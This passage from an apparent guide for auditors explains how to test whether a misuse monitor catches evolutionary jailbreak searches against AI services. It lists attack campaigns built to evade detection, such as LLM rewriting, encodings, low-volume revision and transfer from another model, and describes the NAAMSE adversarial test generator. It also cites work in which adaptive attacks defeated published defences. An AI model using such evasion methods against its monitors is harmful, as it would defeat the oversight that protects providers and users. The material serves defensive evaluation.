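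The benchmark also doesn't test whether a detector can find the generations, bursts or gradual progress of evolving prompts, because the researchers assembled each user's history by random sampling. The jailbreak figures are mildly encouraging because individual jailbreaks were easier to notice than individual split questions.

### A test plan for an auditor

To test whether a monitor catches evolutionary searches, an auditor has to run some. Their target can be harmless. For example, the auditor can set up a test copy of the service that refuses to write about umbrellas, then run searches for prompts that get it to write an umbrella advertisement. The logs will contain refusals, partial answers and successes, as in a real attack. If the monitor uses a harm classifier, the auditor must replace it with one that recognises umbrella advertisements, because the original won't flag them. A refusal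 that comes only from an instruction in the system prompt may be easier to overcome than one from safety training.

The campaigns should cover several kinds of search, because each removes different evidence.

| Type of campaign | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Word changes and crossover | Whether the monitor catches the easiest case |
| Rewriting by a language model | Little shared wording |
| Search that maintains species or rewards novelty | Several small families |
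| Search over encodings | Shared purpose that an embedding may not detect |
| One prompt revised after each reply | Few queries and no bursts |
| Search on another model, then reuse of the result | No failed attempts in the logs |

The auditor should tune the monitor on all but one type, test it on that type, and repeat for each type. Otherwise the monitor may only learn to recognise particular programs. After tuning, the auditor should freeze every setting and run the monitor once on traffic from later weeks, because results from the development weeks may not hold. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, one detector caught 36% to 42% of the campaigns that mixed in ordinary prompts when tested on the development weeks. On 17 later weeks it caught none, partly because ordinary users had become more coordinated.

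*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) describes a test generator for AI agents that can supply some of the searches. It starts from a collection of 128,000 adversarial and 50,000 harmless prompts and scores each reply from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse failures. Below 50, it abandons the prompt and samples elsewhere in the collection. From 50 to 80, it looks for similar prompts, and from 80 up to 100, it mutates the prompt more heavily. At 100, it moves to a new area. Its logs would therefore contain several short families instead of one long one.

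NAAMSE also counts refusing a harmless request as a failure. Pai and colleagues checked this scoring with two useless agents. The one that refused everything scored 4.5 on adversarial prompts, which is safe, but 79.9 on harmless ones. The one that tried to comply with everything scored 69.1 on adversarial prompts and 7.7 on harmless ones. A test of a monitor needs the same check, since a monitor that flags every account has perfect campaign recall.

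In a ten-step run, the full search averaged 79.8, compared with 54.8 for mutation alone and 42.9 without mutation. This is weak evidence about which search is best, because the comparison used one starting prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, the judge and the source of the mutations. NAAMSE also tests agents rather than monitors, so an auditor testing a monitor would have to add accounts, realistic timing and background traffic.

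The background should be real traffic in its original order, including plenty of harmless queries that resemble an attack. The auditor should mix in the campaigns at several dilutions, such as one attack query in 100, in 10,000 and in a million, and run each campaign both from one account and from many. It also helps to run the monitor on the same traffic without the campaign, because an alarm counts as a detection only if it disappears when the campaign is removed.

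The auditor should report campaign recall with a confidence interval. If the monitor catches 40 of 50 campaigns, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. The auditor should also report how many queries were sent before detection. An average would be misleading because it leaves out missed campaigns, so it is clearer to give the share of all campaigns caught by the 10th, 25th, 100th and 1,000th query, and the share caught before the first successful prompt.

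The false-positive rate should be reported per account over a stated period, again with an interval. Accounts active in the same week are not independent, because they may react to the same homework deadline or news story. The study of model copying had no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic. If the samples were independent, this would suggest a rate below about 0.3%, but they came from only 24 weeks, and counting weeks instead of samples raises the bound to about 12%. An auditor can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole weeks to calculate the interval.

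Finally, some testers should know how the monitor works, receive its verdicts and have time to adapt, as in the two-month exercise by Brown and colleagues. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The auditor should report these testers' results separately from those of the automated campaigns and share any working evasion only with the provider.

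### Signs of a weak evaluation

- The test uses a fixed set of known jailbreaks. Jannawar found that systems which resisted a library of 279 prompts gave way to evolved ones within three to five generations.
- The attacks come unchanged from earlier papers and run on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues criticise this practice because such attacks take no account of the defence.
- The monitor trained on the same types of search that it faces in the test.
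- Someone chose the alarm threshold after looking at the test results.
- Attacks make up a tenth or more of the traffic, and the evaluation includes no test at lower shares.
- The false-positive rate is per query only, or the harmless traffic contains no templates, optimisers or reworded questions.
- The evaluation counts the campaigns that the monitor caught but not how many harmful answers came first.
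- Nothing went wrong. The model-copying study recorded 184 predictions before its experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed.
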